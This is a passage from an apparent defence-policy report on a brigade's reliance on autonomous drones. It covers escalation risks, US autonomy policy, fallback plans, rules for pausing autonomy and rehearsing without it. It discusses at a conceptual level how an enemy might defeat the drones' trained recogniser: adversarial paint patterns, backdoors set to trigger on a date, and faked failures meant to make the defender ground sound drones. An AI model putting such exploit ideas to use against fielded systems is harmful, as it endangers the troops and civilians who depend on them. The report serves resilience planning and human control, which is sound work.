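| Strike | Partly; missed targets can be attacked again, but wrong targets can't be restored | Minutes to hours, if the force keeps some weapons back | Mixed |
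| Reconnaissance | Usually, by looking again with something else | Hours | Fairly high, with spot checks |
| Logistics | Usually, at the cost of delay | Days | High |

A model trained for early warning has little to learn from because, as CNAS notes, there are hardly any examples of rare events such as a nuclear attack. Scharre gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a new satellite system reported five American missiles. Petrov knew that new systems often fail, and he thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense. Ground radars detected nothing. He put the odds that the attack was real at about 50/50 and reported a malfunction. He used knowledge from outside the warning system, which an automated system might not have had. Kunertova recommends that NATO diversify its early-warning systems, which would also make it harder for one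 exploit to disable them all.

Air defence is the hardest case. Its failures are irreversible, which is a reason not to automate it, but missiles can arrive too fast and from too many directions for a crew to respond. Automation can also lead to accidents, and in 2003 Patriot missile batteries were involved in several friendly-fire incidents. It is probably best to automate the defence but split it between systems that don't share a model or a sensor, so that a single exploit can't disable all of it.

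For strike, the commander can buy time by launching a few drones first and holding the rest back.

The brigade can rely more on AI for logistics, because a wrong forecast of fuel or spare parts usually causes delay rather than disaster. Kunertova also thinks an enemy is comparatively unlikely to attack AI that predicts maintenance needs. But an ammunition shortage on the first morning would be disastrous, so the brigade should stock enough for the opening battle without waiting for the software to order it.

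The US Army isn't following this order. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists the systems that the army, in a memorandum of 1 October 2026, said it wants to field faster, by fiscal year 2028. They include autonomous artillery and missile fire, combat vehicles and target acquisition, as well as resupply by boat, which should come first by the test of reversibility.

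### How dependence can make a war more likely

A force's reliance on autonomy also affects whether it has to fight at all. In *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, Schneider (2016) describes a capability/vulnerability paradox. Digital technology makes armed forces much stronger, but the more they depend on it, the more an opponent gains by disabling it first. A dependent state may then have to choose between absorbing a crippling first strike and striking first while its systems still work. In the abstract of a later version, Schneider says the danger depends on both how much a force relies on a capability and how well adversaries can exploit its vulnerabilities. She expects centralisation and dependence on data to increase the danger.

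An exploit that is about to expire also puts its holder under pressure to attack while it still works. Suppose the neighbour learns that the brigade will fit thermal cameras to its drones in eight weeks. In the earlier example, the neighbour's generals gave an invasion an 80 percent chance of success if the drones missed and 20 percent if they hit. A government with no other reason to invade that year might decide that it must do so within eight weeks or lose the chance. *Causes of War* by Van Evera covers such windows of opportunity and vulnerability in a separate chapter from first-move advantages. The brigade can shorten this window by fitting the cameras quietly and announcing them, if at all, once they are in place.

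The same figures show how both sides can become overconfident. The neighbour trusts its pattern, and the defender trusts its trials and expects the drones to hit, so each gives itself an 80 percent chance of winning. Both have real evidence, but they can't both be right. CNAS expects such miscalculations to become more common as military power moves into software, which is harder to count than tanks. It adds that AI might instead improve intelligence enough to make rivals' strength easier to judge.

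CSET describes three ways in which AI failures could make a crisis worse. An attack on an opponent's AI could cause failures that the attacker didn't foresee and that could spread. An insecure or badly trained system could give leaders false information. And leaders who discover that someone has compromised their AI might escalate deliberately, because they no longer know which of their weapons will work. The third applies directly to the brigade. If its staff find a backdoor in the drones during a crisis, the government may feel pressed to use them before the enemy triggers it.

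Even looking for the enemy's exploit can be dangerous. In its study of cyber defence, CSET reasons that the best protection against an imminent attack on a trained model may be to break into the attacker's networks and learn how the attack works. But the attacker may see that intrusion as preparation for war, or conclude that its exploit is about to become useless. CSET calls its forecast speculative, and no publicly known crisis has gone this way.

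Other work suggests that the effect depends on circumstances. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that optimists and pessimists about cyber conflict each describe only part of how it affects a crisis. When Kunertova's workshop considered an AI-enabled drone attack on the Baltic region, participants preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare. She concludes that damage and casualties drive escalation more than the use of AI does. But she also warns that leaders may struggle to tell foreign interference from an ordinary system failure, a distinction they would need to make in a crisis.

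### Whether uncertainty deters the attacker

A reasonable objection is that a government unsure whether its exploit will work may decide not to start a war. Kunertova recommends that NATO encourage such doubts by showing that it is resilient while keeping its sensitive AI systems opaque to adversaries, an approach she calls deterring by ambiguity.

This does little against an enemy that expects to win anyway, and it works only if the enemy's leaders hear about the doubts. An engineer may give the pattern a 60 percent chance of working, but the cabinet may hear only that it works. The defender also has doubts of its own, which could push it towards striking first, according to Schneider and CSET. Ambiguity may deter an attack in calm years, but the brigade shouldn't count on it in a crisis.

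### What current policy requires

The main American rule is still the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. It sets requirements for developing and using these weapons but bans no particular one, Breaking Defense reports. Commanders must use them with appropriate care and follow the law of war and safety rules (Garamone 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* showed that the 2012 version did not require a human in the loop to approve each attack, although many people, including some officers, believe American policy does. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon declines to discuss reviews of particular weapons, so outsiders can't easily check how it applies the directive.

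On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have been made public by early December.

The memorandum directs agencies to speed up their use of AI, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable and robust. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance even outside intended operating conditions. Agencies must also ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies can't fully prove that they have met this requirement, because a contract can bind a supplier but no contract or test can show that an enemy lacks a secret exploit.

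An April 2026 revision moved US targeting doctrine further towards autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes the revision as foreseeing AI starting actions while humans monitor it. The revision says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also tells forces not to depend too much on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, so the change concerns future systems more than present practice.

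A memo on counter-drone weapons comes closest to the payoff table. Hegseth signed it on 28 September 2026 and issued a corrected copy in November. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon, and officials should give interim approval when tests point to low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. That rule is sensible for a gun, but when a weapon uses a trained model, someone has to decide whether each retraining counts as a material change. In the brigade's case, they would have to decide every two months.

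None of these rules appears to limit how much of an opening battle may depend on one model, so in practice commanders and the people who buy their equipment decide.

Allied policy is harder to establish. According to Kunertova, NATO's 2024 AI strategy encourages members to anticipate the risks of an adversary's AI. She also recommends that NATO keep the ability to pass information over secondary systems that its forces have practised using. The only sign of a change in British policy in 2026 is an unconfirmed newspaper report, relayed by 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, that the government may let AI choose targets.

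## Planning and rehearsing for the failure of a whole fleet

Under mixed reliance, the brigade still has guns and crews when its drones stop working, but they will help on the first morning of a war only if someone has already decided what they should do. The brigade needs a written plan, rules for when to use it, and practice under realistic conditions.

### Four steps to a fallback plan

The staff begin by naming the few missions that the brigade must carry out whatever happens. The list has to be short because a fallback mode, a simpler way of operating prepared in advance, will nearly always do less than the drones did. The hypothetical brigade picks four missions: warning of air attack, protecting its ammunition, blocking the two roads that enemy tanks could use, and passing orders. It leaves out strikes far behind the front, which it can do without for a week.

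Next, the staff assume that all 450 drones with a recogniser are useless for a stated time, so that they can work out how many missiles and crews the fallback needs. That time should be at least as long as the software takes to repair. Suppose the brigade needs 6 hours to get footage to the manufacturer, who takes 12 hours to find the cause and 72 to retrain the model and run a short trial. Delivery takes 8 hours, and ten technicians need another 10 to load the 300 type A drones. The total is 108 hours, or four and a half days, if nothing goes wrong. Israel took about four days to cut its losses over Egypt in 1973, and Ukraine's air defences took about three to recover in 2022. *Building PACE Capabilities for the Current Threat Environment* (Sledjeski and Bristow, 2025) advises American utilities and emergency managers to plan for weeks rather than days after a large cyberattack. The brigade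 settles on seven days and considers the second week separately.

The staff then assign a fallback to each mission, and finally check that it doesn't depend on whatever made the drones fail.

| Mission | Fallback for seven days | What it must not share with the drones |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of air attack | Radars with human operators; lookouts with field telephones | Recogniser, radio network |
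| Protecting ammunition | Crewed guns; stores spread over several sites | Target data from the drones' software |
| Blocking the two roads | Anti-tank missile crews, artillery and obstacles | Satellite network N, which carries the scouts' video |
| Passing orders | Telephone wire, long-range HF radio, couriers | Network N, the drones' servers |

The easiest way to check this is to add a column to the dependency table for each fallback. Some shared parts are hard to see. Sledjeski and Bristow point out that a line from one telephone company may run through another company's equipment, so two contracts may buy only one route. In 2024, Hurricane Helene knocked out 74 percent of the mobile-phone sites in western North Carolina. The state's backup radio network also had trouble, partly because debris stopped crews from refuelling the generators at its towers. The table should therefore include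 fuel, roads and people. If the best drone operators are also listed as missile crew, they can't do both jobs when half the drones still work.

### Applying the PACE scheme to an air base

Armed forces already use PACE plans to arrange fallbacks, mostly for communications. Each plan lists a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency means of doing the same job. NCSWIC (2023), a council of American officials who coordinate public-safety communications, defines the primary as the normal method and the alternate as its backup. Users turn to the contingency when both have failed, and to the emergency means when nothing else works. Breaking Defense's *Picking up the PACE* (2026) describes a typical army plan that starts with secure FM radio and falls back to satellite calls, then HF radio, then an infrared strobe light or a runner.

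Sledjeski and Bristow expect each level to survive a larger failure than the one before. The alternate need only survive a single failure in the primary, so a second telephone company will do. The contingency should survive the failure of a whole system. At the emergency level, planners should assume that ordinary commercial networks are down over a wide area. Sledjeski and Bristow accept satellite links as a contingency but not as the emergency means, because satellites depend on ground stations and electricity, and many other users will switch to them at once.

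The same scheme can apply to a base that relies on autonomous interceptors, small drones that destroy attacking drones in flight. The table uses invented figures to show how many of 40 attacking drones each means of defense would stop.

| Level | Means of defence | What it shares with the primary | Attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Interceptors find and chase attackers themselves | | 36 |
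| Alternate | Pilots fly the same interceptors by video | Airframes, launchers, radio link | 18 |
| Contingency | Crewed guns with their own radar and generator | Nothing in the dependency table | 14 |
| Emergency | Lookouts, machine guns, shelters and decoys | Nothing in the dependency table | 5 |

Flying by hand protects the base if the recogniser fails, and a reserve version of the model might too. Neither helps if the launchers or the radio link fail, so the guns are the first fallback that could survive the loss of the whole fleet. But the guns stop only 14 attackers instead of 36, so the base commander should decide in peacetime what to give up at each level of fallback. If only the guns are left, they might cover just the runway and the fuel store, while the aircraft move elsewhere.

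Lieutenant General Matthew McFarlane, who commands the US Army's I Corps, said in August 2026 that traditional PACE plans "are dead". He argued that soldiers can't work through a list by hand while an enemy jams several frequency bands at once, Breaking Defense reports. He is probably right about this base. If its radar detects attackers 15 kilometres away flying at 180 kilometres an hour, they will arrive in five minutes. A crew that needs two minutes to notice each failure and switch will reach the guns after two switches, with one minute left.

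McFarlane wants a network that automatically splits up data and sends it over several routes at once. That would remove the delay, but every command post might then share the same routing software, which could have its own flaw. The base can get much of the benefit by having gunners take their posts at every alert, alongside the interceptors. But they shouldn't always switch on their radar, because an enemy could record its signal and, as McFarlane warned, can locate and target anything that transmits.

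### Holding part of the fleet back

In staged commitment, the brigade launches some drones first and holds the rest back. This limits how many drones it can lose to an exploit the enemy has kept in reserve, but it makes the opening attack weaker.

Suppose the brigade has 300 type A drones, each with a 94 percent chance of hitting a tank normally and a 10 percent chance if the enemy's pattern works. If it launches them all at once, it can expect 282 hits without the pattern and 30 with it. Under the staged plan, it launches 60 and waits an hour for results. By then the tanks have advanced and spread out, so each later hit is worth 20 percent less than an early one. Without the pattern, the staged plan is worth about 237 early hits. With it, the brigade gets only 6 hits from the first 60 drones but still has 240 to use after the repair. If those later hits are worth half as much as early ones,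 the plan is worth about 119 early hits.

The staged plan loses 45 hits if the drones work and gains 89 if the enemy has beaten them. It does better on average when the chance that the enemy has a working exploit is above about 34 percent. If the brigade can review footage faster and shorten the wait, so that later hits lose only 5 percent of their value, the threshold for holding a reserve falls to about 11 percent.

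The brigade would normally need only ten drones, not sixty, to discover that something is wrong. In smoke, when the recogniser finds only 70 percent of tanks, the chance that eight or more of ten drones miss is about 0.2 percent. If the pattern works, the chance is about 93 percent. The real rate of false alarms would be higher than 0.2 percent, because smoke often affects all ten drones at once. The first group should include every type and software version the brigade plans to use, because ten hits by type A drones prove little about type B.

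An enemy that expects this plan could send unpainted tanks first and keep the painted ones for the main attack. The brigade should check the results of every wave and not commit its last drones just because the first wave succeeded.

### Telling an attack from a malfunction in the first hours

New autonomous systems sometimes fail in groups without any enemy action. In May 2025, the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats, but they rejected their inputs and idled. Crews were still towing boats ashore at 9 the next morning, according to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a critical blog post about the software supplier Anduril. That July, a drone boat stalled in a test off California. While officials worked on a software glitch, a second boat hit it and vaulted over its deck, according to The Japan Times (2025). If either failure had happened on the first morning of a war,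 the operators might reasonably have suspected an attack.

A cluster of failures should therefore raise the staff's suspicion without settling the matter. Suppose they think there is a 30 percent chance that the enemy has attacked the drones' software, sensors or links that morning. They expect to see a cluster of failures with 90 percent probability if it has and 20 percent if it hasn't. In 100 such mornings, 30 would involve an attack and 27 of those would show a cluster. The other 70 would show 14. Of the 41 mornings with a cluster, 27 involve an attack:

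0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 66 percent

The result depends heavily on how often the drones fail for ordinary reasons. If clusters appeared on 60 percent of mornings without an attack, the same cluster would raise the estimate only to 39 percent. Attacks are therefore harder to detect in a fleet that often breaks down. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a test in which attackers rebooted a weapon system. Its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. On another system, the intrusion alarm detected the attackers, but nobody noticed because it was always red.

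More evidence can change the estimate quickly. Suppose video shows drones flying steadily past tanks while reporting no faults. If the staff would expect this in 80 percent of attacks but only 10 percent of other clusters, the chance of attack rises from 66 to about 94 percent. This calculation assumes that the two signs are independent once the cause is known. If both come from the same faulty video feed, the staff have counted one piece of evidence twice.

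| What to check | Suggests an attack | Suggests a malfunction | Suggests battle damage or weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which drones fail | Drones that share a model, link or update, but only near the enemy | Drones from one version or batch, even far from the enemy | Drones near explosions, smoke or fog, whatever their version |
| When it starts | As the enemy begins to move | After an update, or on reaching a certain date or place | After shelling or a change in the weather |
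| What the drone reports | No faults and high confidence in a wrong answer | Error codes, restarts or impossible readings | Lost parts, or dark and blurred pictures |

None of these signs is conclusive. A backdoor set to start on a certain date can look like an ordinary software fault. To help narrow the search, the brigade can test-fly a drone at an unpainted tank behind its own lines, with the same software and, if possible, in similar light. If the drone recognises that tank but misses the enemy's, the cause is probably something in the scene, such as paint or smoke. If it misses both, engineers should check the software, the camera and the latest update.

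Even with plenty of time, investigators may not find a single cause. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) reports that the Navy's safety report on its April 2025 drone tests blamed the radios and a separate network system as well as Starlink. The reasons for intermittent connection losses in later tests weren't immediately clear. The brigade can pause launches and send crews to the guns before anyone knows the cause. It needs to know the cause only to decide which drones to repair and when to trust them again.

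### Who may suspend autonomy, and how it returns

The commander should set these rules in peacetime, because people who are arguing over the cause may keep launching drones while they argue. The invented brigade fits its rules on one card:

1. Any launch officer may pause one type of drone for 30 minutes if eight of the last ten missed, and must pause it at once if a drone turns towards friendly troops.
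2. The brigade's operations officer may extend the pause to six hours after talking to the engineers.
3. Only the commander may suspend a type for longer, or suspend all types together.
4. Every pause ends on time unless someone with the authority renews it.
5. Before full use resumes, ten drones fly against the enemy and at least five must hit.

The fifth rule works even if nobody has found the cause. Drones that still hit only 10 percent of tanks would pass about 0.2 percent of the time, while drones that hit 70 percent in smoke would pass about 95 percent of the time. A shared cause such as smoke again makes these figures less exact. The brigade should still return to full use of the drones in stages, because the enemy may have a second pattern.

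Junior officers may lose contact with headquarters when they need a decision. Sledjeski and Bristow recommend triggers that work without a message. For instance, if the control centre has been silent for a set number of hours, staff take an agreed action or send someone to ask. A launch officer who can't reach the brigade might switch to the fallback for the two roads after 30 minutes and keep the remaining drones on the ground.

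Air defence needs a different rule, because an interceptor can't stop an attack while it is switched off. Operators at the base should first move to manual control and start firing the guns. They should switch off the automatic mode only if it endangers their own side.

American lawmakers have proposed requiring some of the necessary equipment. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would require designs that let operators detect unintended behaviour and deactivate a system that shows it. Rules that a Senate panel approved in 2026 would also require fail-safe manual control, monitoring data and records of how a system selected its targets, according to Arms Control Today. Even with these measures, each force would have to decide who may deactivate a system and when.

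### An enemy who wants the defender to switch off sound systems

The enemy can also exploit a quick suspension rule. If the failure of ten drones grounds 300 for a day, the enemy can aim to cause only a small failure. It might use a decoy that works only at one crossing, jam a few units in an unusual way, or spread a rumour about a backdoor.

RUSI's *Control, Alt, Influence* (2026) is a speculative article about how the United States might use this approach against Iran, by degrading communications just enough that they still work but users begin to doubt them. It also mentions that, after Hezbollah's pagers exploded in 2024, Iranian officials alluded to inspections of the Revolutionary Guards' own communication devices. The attack on Hezbollah may therefore have also taken up the Guards' time and reduced their confidence in their equipment.

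The staff can add this possibility to their estimate. Suppose they put the chance of a real exploit at 30 percent, a feint at 10 percent and neither at 60 percent, and assume that a feint produces a cluster 90 percent of the time. After a cluster, the chances become about 56 percent for a real exploit, 19 percent for a feint and 25 percent for an ordinary malfunction. Most of the drones are therefore still sound in nearly half of such cases.

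The brigade's rules limit the damage from a feint because they ground only one type at a time, each pause expires quickly, and a small trial can return the fleet to service. The staff should also keep the exact triggers for a pause secret, because an enemy that knew eight misses would stop the launches could deliberately cause them.

A short pause does much less harm than a long one. If the brigade stops for 30 minutes and then sends ten drones, a feint gains the enemy perhaps an hour. The commander might accept several false alarms of that length to avoid wasting 240 drones on painted tanks, but not while the tanks are crossing the river.

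### Rehearsing without autonomy

American military bases test their fallbacks for electricity by cutting off the power. MIT Lincoln Laboratory had done this at 33 installations by September 2025, in exercises that lasted up to 15 hours and affected more than 800,000 people, according to MIT News' *Power-outage exercises strengthen the resilience of US bases*. Batteries failed, generators ran out of fuel, and computer rooms overheated because nobody had connected the air conditioning to backup power. Some staff discovered that a generator supported only part of their building. At one base, a fire-suppression system went off by accident and filled a hangar with foam.

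Ordinary checks had missed some of these problems. Gest (2025), in *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness*, reports that the required monthly generator tests at some installations ran the engines for a few minutes without fully disconnecting the grid, so staff couldn't tell which functions had backup power. An army engineer who manages the exercises told her that most of the faults were easy to correct once found. Installations must submit plans for correcting the faults, and the law requires each military department to hold at least five such exercises a year through fiscal year 2032.

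The brigade can copy this method by switching off every recogniser for 24 hours and carrying on with the exercise. The U.S. Air Force runs its outages for 12 hours at times of peak demand and tells the date only to those who need to know it. By contrast, an eight-hour exercise at Camp Humphreys in South Korea on 1 April 2026 cut power only to selected facilities. *No power, no problem* (Nagan, 2026) calls it "carefully choreographed". An exercise like that is a sensible first attempt, but it can't measure how people react to surprise.

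No comparable American law appears to require units to practice fighting without their AI. After fiscal year 2022, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, recommended that every major exercise include fighting through a cyberattack as an objective. In fiscal year 2023, it found that relatively simple cyberattacks delivered by radio critically disrupted missions.

Large forces can do well without a system they normally depend on if they have prepared. In a 1988 exercise in Germany, the US 1st Cavalry Division moved 4,534 vehicles more than 150 kilometres in 42 hours without transmitting by radio. McGovern (2025), in *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield*, credits a rehearsal and the staff at refuelling stops who controlled the movement. The move was a road march without any fighting, so it is weak evidence of how a division would cope in combat. McGovern also warns that today's combined-arms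 battalions may not be skilled enough with HF radios, one of the brigade's fallbacks.

A more recent exercise suggests what a crewed fallback might face. In April and May 2026, about 3,500 Americans, mostly from an armoured brigade, trained in Germany against a force that included Ukrainian drone operators. US officials reportedly said the drones had effectively eliminated the brigade in simulated combat. Gökmen (2026), in *Ukrainian drones outperform US forces in Germany exercise*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, adds that the Americans did better after they improved their concealment, dispersal and electronic warfare. When the invented brigade switches off its own drones, it should let the opposing side keep flying, because an exercise in which both sides lose their drones would make anti-tank crews look safer than they are.

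Those crews need enough people and stocks for all seven days. Suppose the fallback needs 12 missile launchers, each with three shifts of three soldiers. That takes 108 trained soldiers, or about 127 if 15 percent are absent or wounded. If each launcher fires six missiles a day, the brigade needs 504 missiles within reach. Annual exercises alone won't keep so many people skilled. Sledjeski and Bristow found that most participants in a 2024 exercise for American infrastructure operators rarely practised their PACE plans, and they recommend short weekly drills for every shift. Each week, the brigade could have one missile crew practise setting up and one pilot practise flying without the recogniser.

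The exercise should also produce records that engineers can use to find faults. DTE&A, the Pentagon office for developmental testing, wants weapon systems to report enough about a cyber event for someone to correct the problem during or after a mission. For each drone, the brigade needs the software version, the images the recogniser received, its outputs and confidence levels, and the state of the link. An attack drone destroys its own memory when it hits something, so it should transmit these records in flight where it can, and a scout should film some of the attacks. An isolated computer should store a copy that an intruder on the main network can't alter. Someone also has to read the records. GAO found tests in which logs had recorded the attackers' activity but operators never reviewed them.

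The last step to rehearse is delivering repaired software. GAO describes a weapon programme that was supposed to apply patches within 21 days, although fully testing a patch could take months. Some deployed systems could receive updates only when they returned to certain places. The brigade can send a harmless test version through the whole route, with the usual network switched off, and time each stage. If the courier takes three days instead of eight hours, the seven-day assumption is too short and the missile stocks are too small.

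### How fallback plans go wrong

| Fault in the plan | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The fallback exists only on paper | Nobody can give the date when it last did the job with the primary switched off |
| The fallback shares a satellite link or another part | Both stop at the same moment in an exercise; a supplier can't say which network carries its traffic |
| Too few people can operate it | One name appears in two posts; the second shift has never fired the weapon |
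| Stocks are too small | The exercise ends before anyone has to refuel or reload |
| The contact list is out of date or only online | Staff can't find a number when the network is off |
| Exercises find faults that nobody repairs | The same fault appears in two reports in a row |
| The brigade can't restore the system itself | Work stops until the manufacturer's engineers arrive |

Several of these faults are common. GAO describes one weapon system in which only 1 of 20 known cyber vulnerabilities had been corrected by the next assessment, and another that operators couldn't restore without outside help. In the infrastructure exercise, many emergency managers weren't sure whether their printed contact lists were complete or current.

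A shared satellite link is harder to remove because it may be worth having. After Starlink's failure in August 2025 stranded the Navy's boats, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Jeans that the service's ready availability justified the risk of a future outage. That may well be true for the primary link, but it is a poor reason to use Starlink for the fallback too.

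### A checklist for the reviewer

The reviewer should ask to see evidence for each answer, such as a dated exercise report, a staff roster or a stock count.

1. Which missions must continue, and who decided to leave out the others?
2. For how many days does the plan assume the fleet is lost, and does a timed repair support that number?
3. Does the dependency table include every fallback, with its power, fuel, data and people?
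4. Which fallback still works if the recogniser, the satellite network and satellite navigation all fail together?
5. Can the crews use the fallback in the time an attack would give them?
6. How many drones stay back in the first wave, and what result releases them?
7. How often do drones fail in clusters in peacetime, and has that rate changed?
8. Who may pause the drones at three in the morning without contact with headquarters?
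9. When does a pause expire, and what must the drones do before they return to full use?
10. What would the brigade lose if the enemy faked a small failure every day?
11. When did the unit last fight without autonomy, against an enemy that kept its own drones and without knowing the date in advance?
12. Are there enough trained people for every shift and enough ammunition for every day in the plan?
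13. Who reads the logs, and could an intruder alter them?
14. When did repaired software last travel the whole route to the last drone, and how long did it take?
15. Which faults from the previous exercise remain, and who has the money to fix them?
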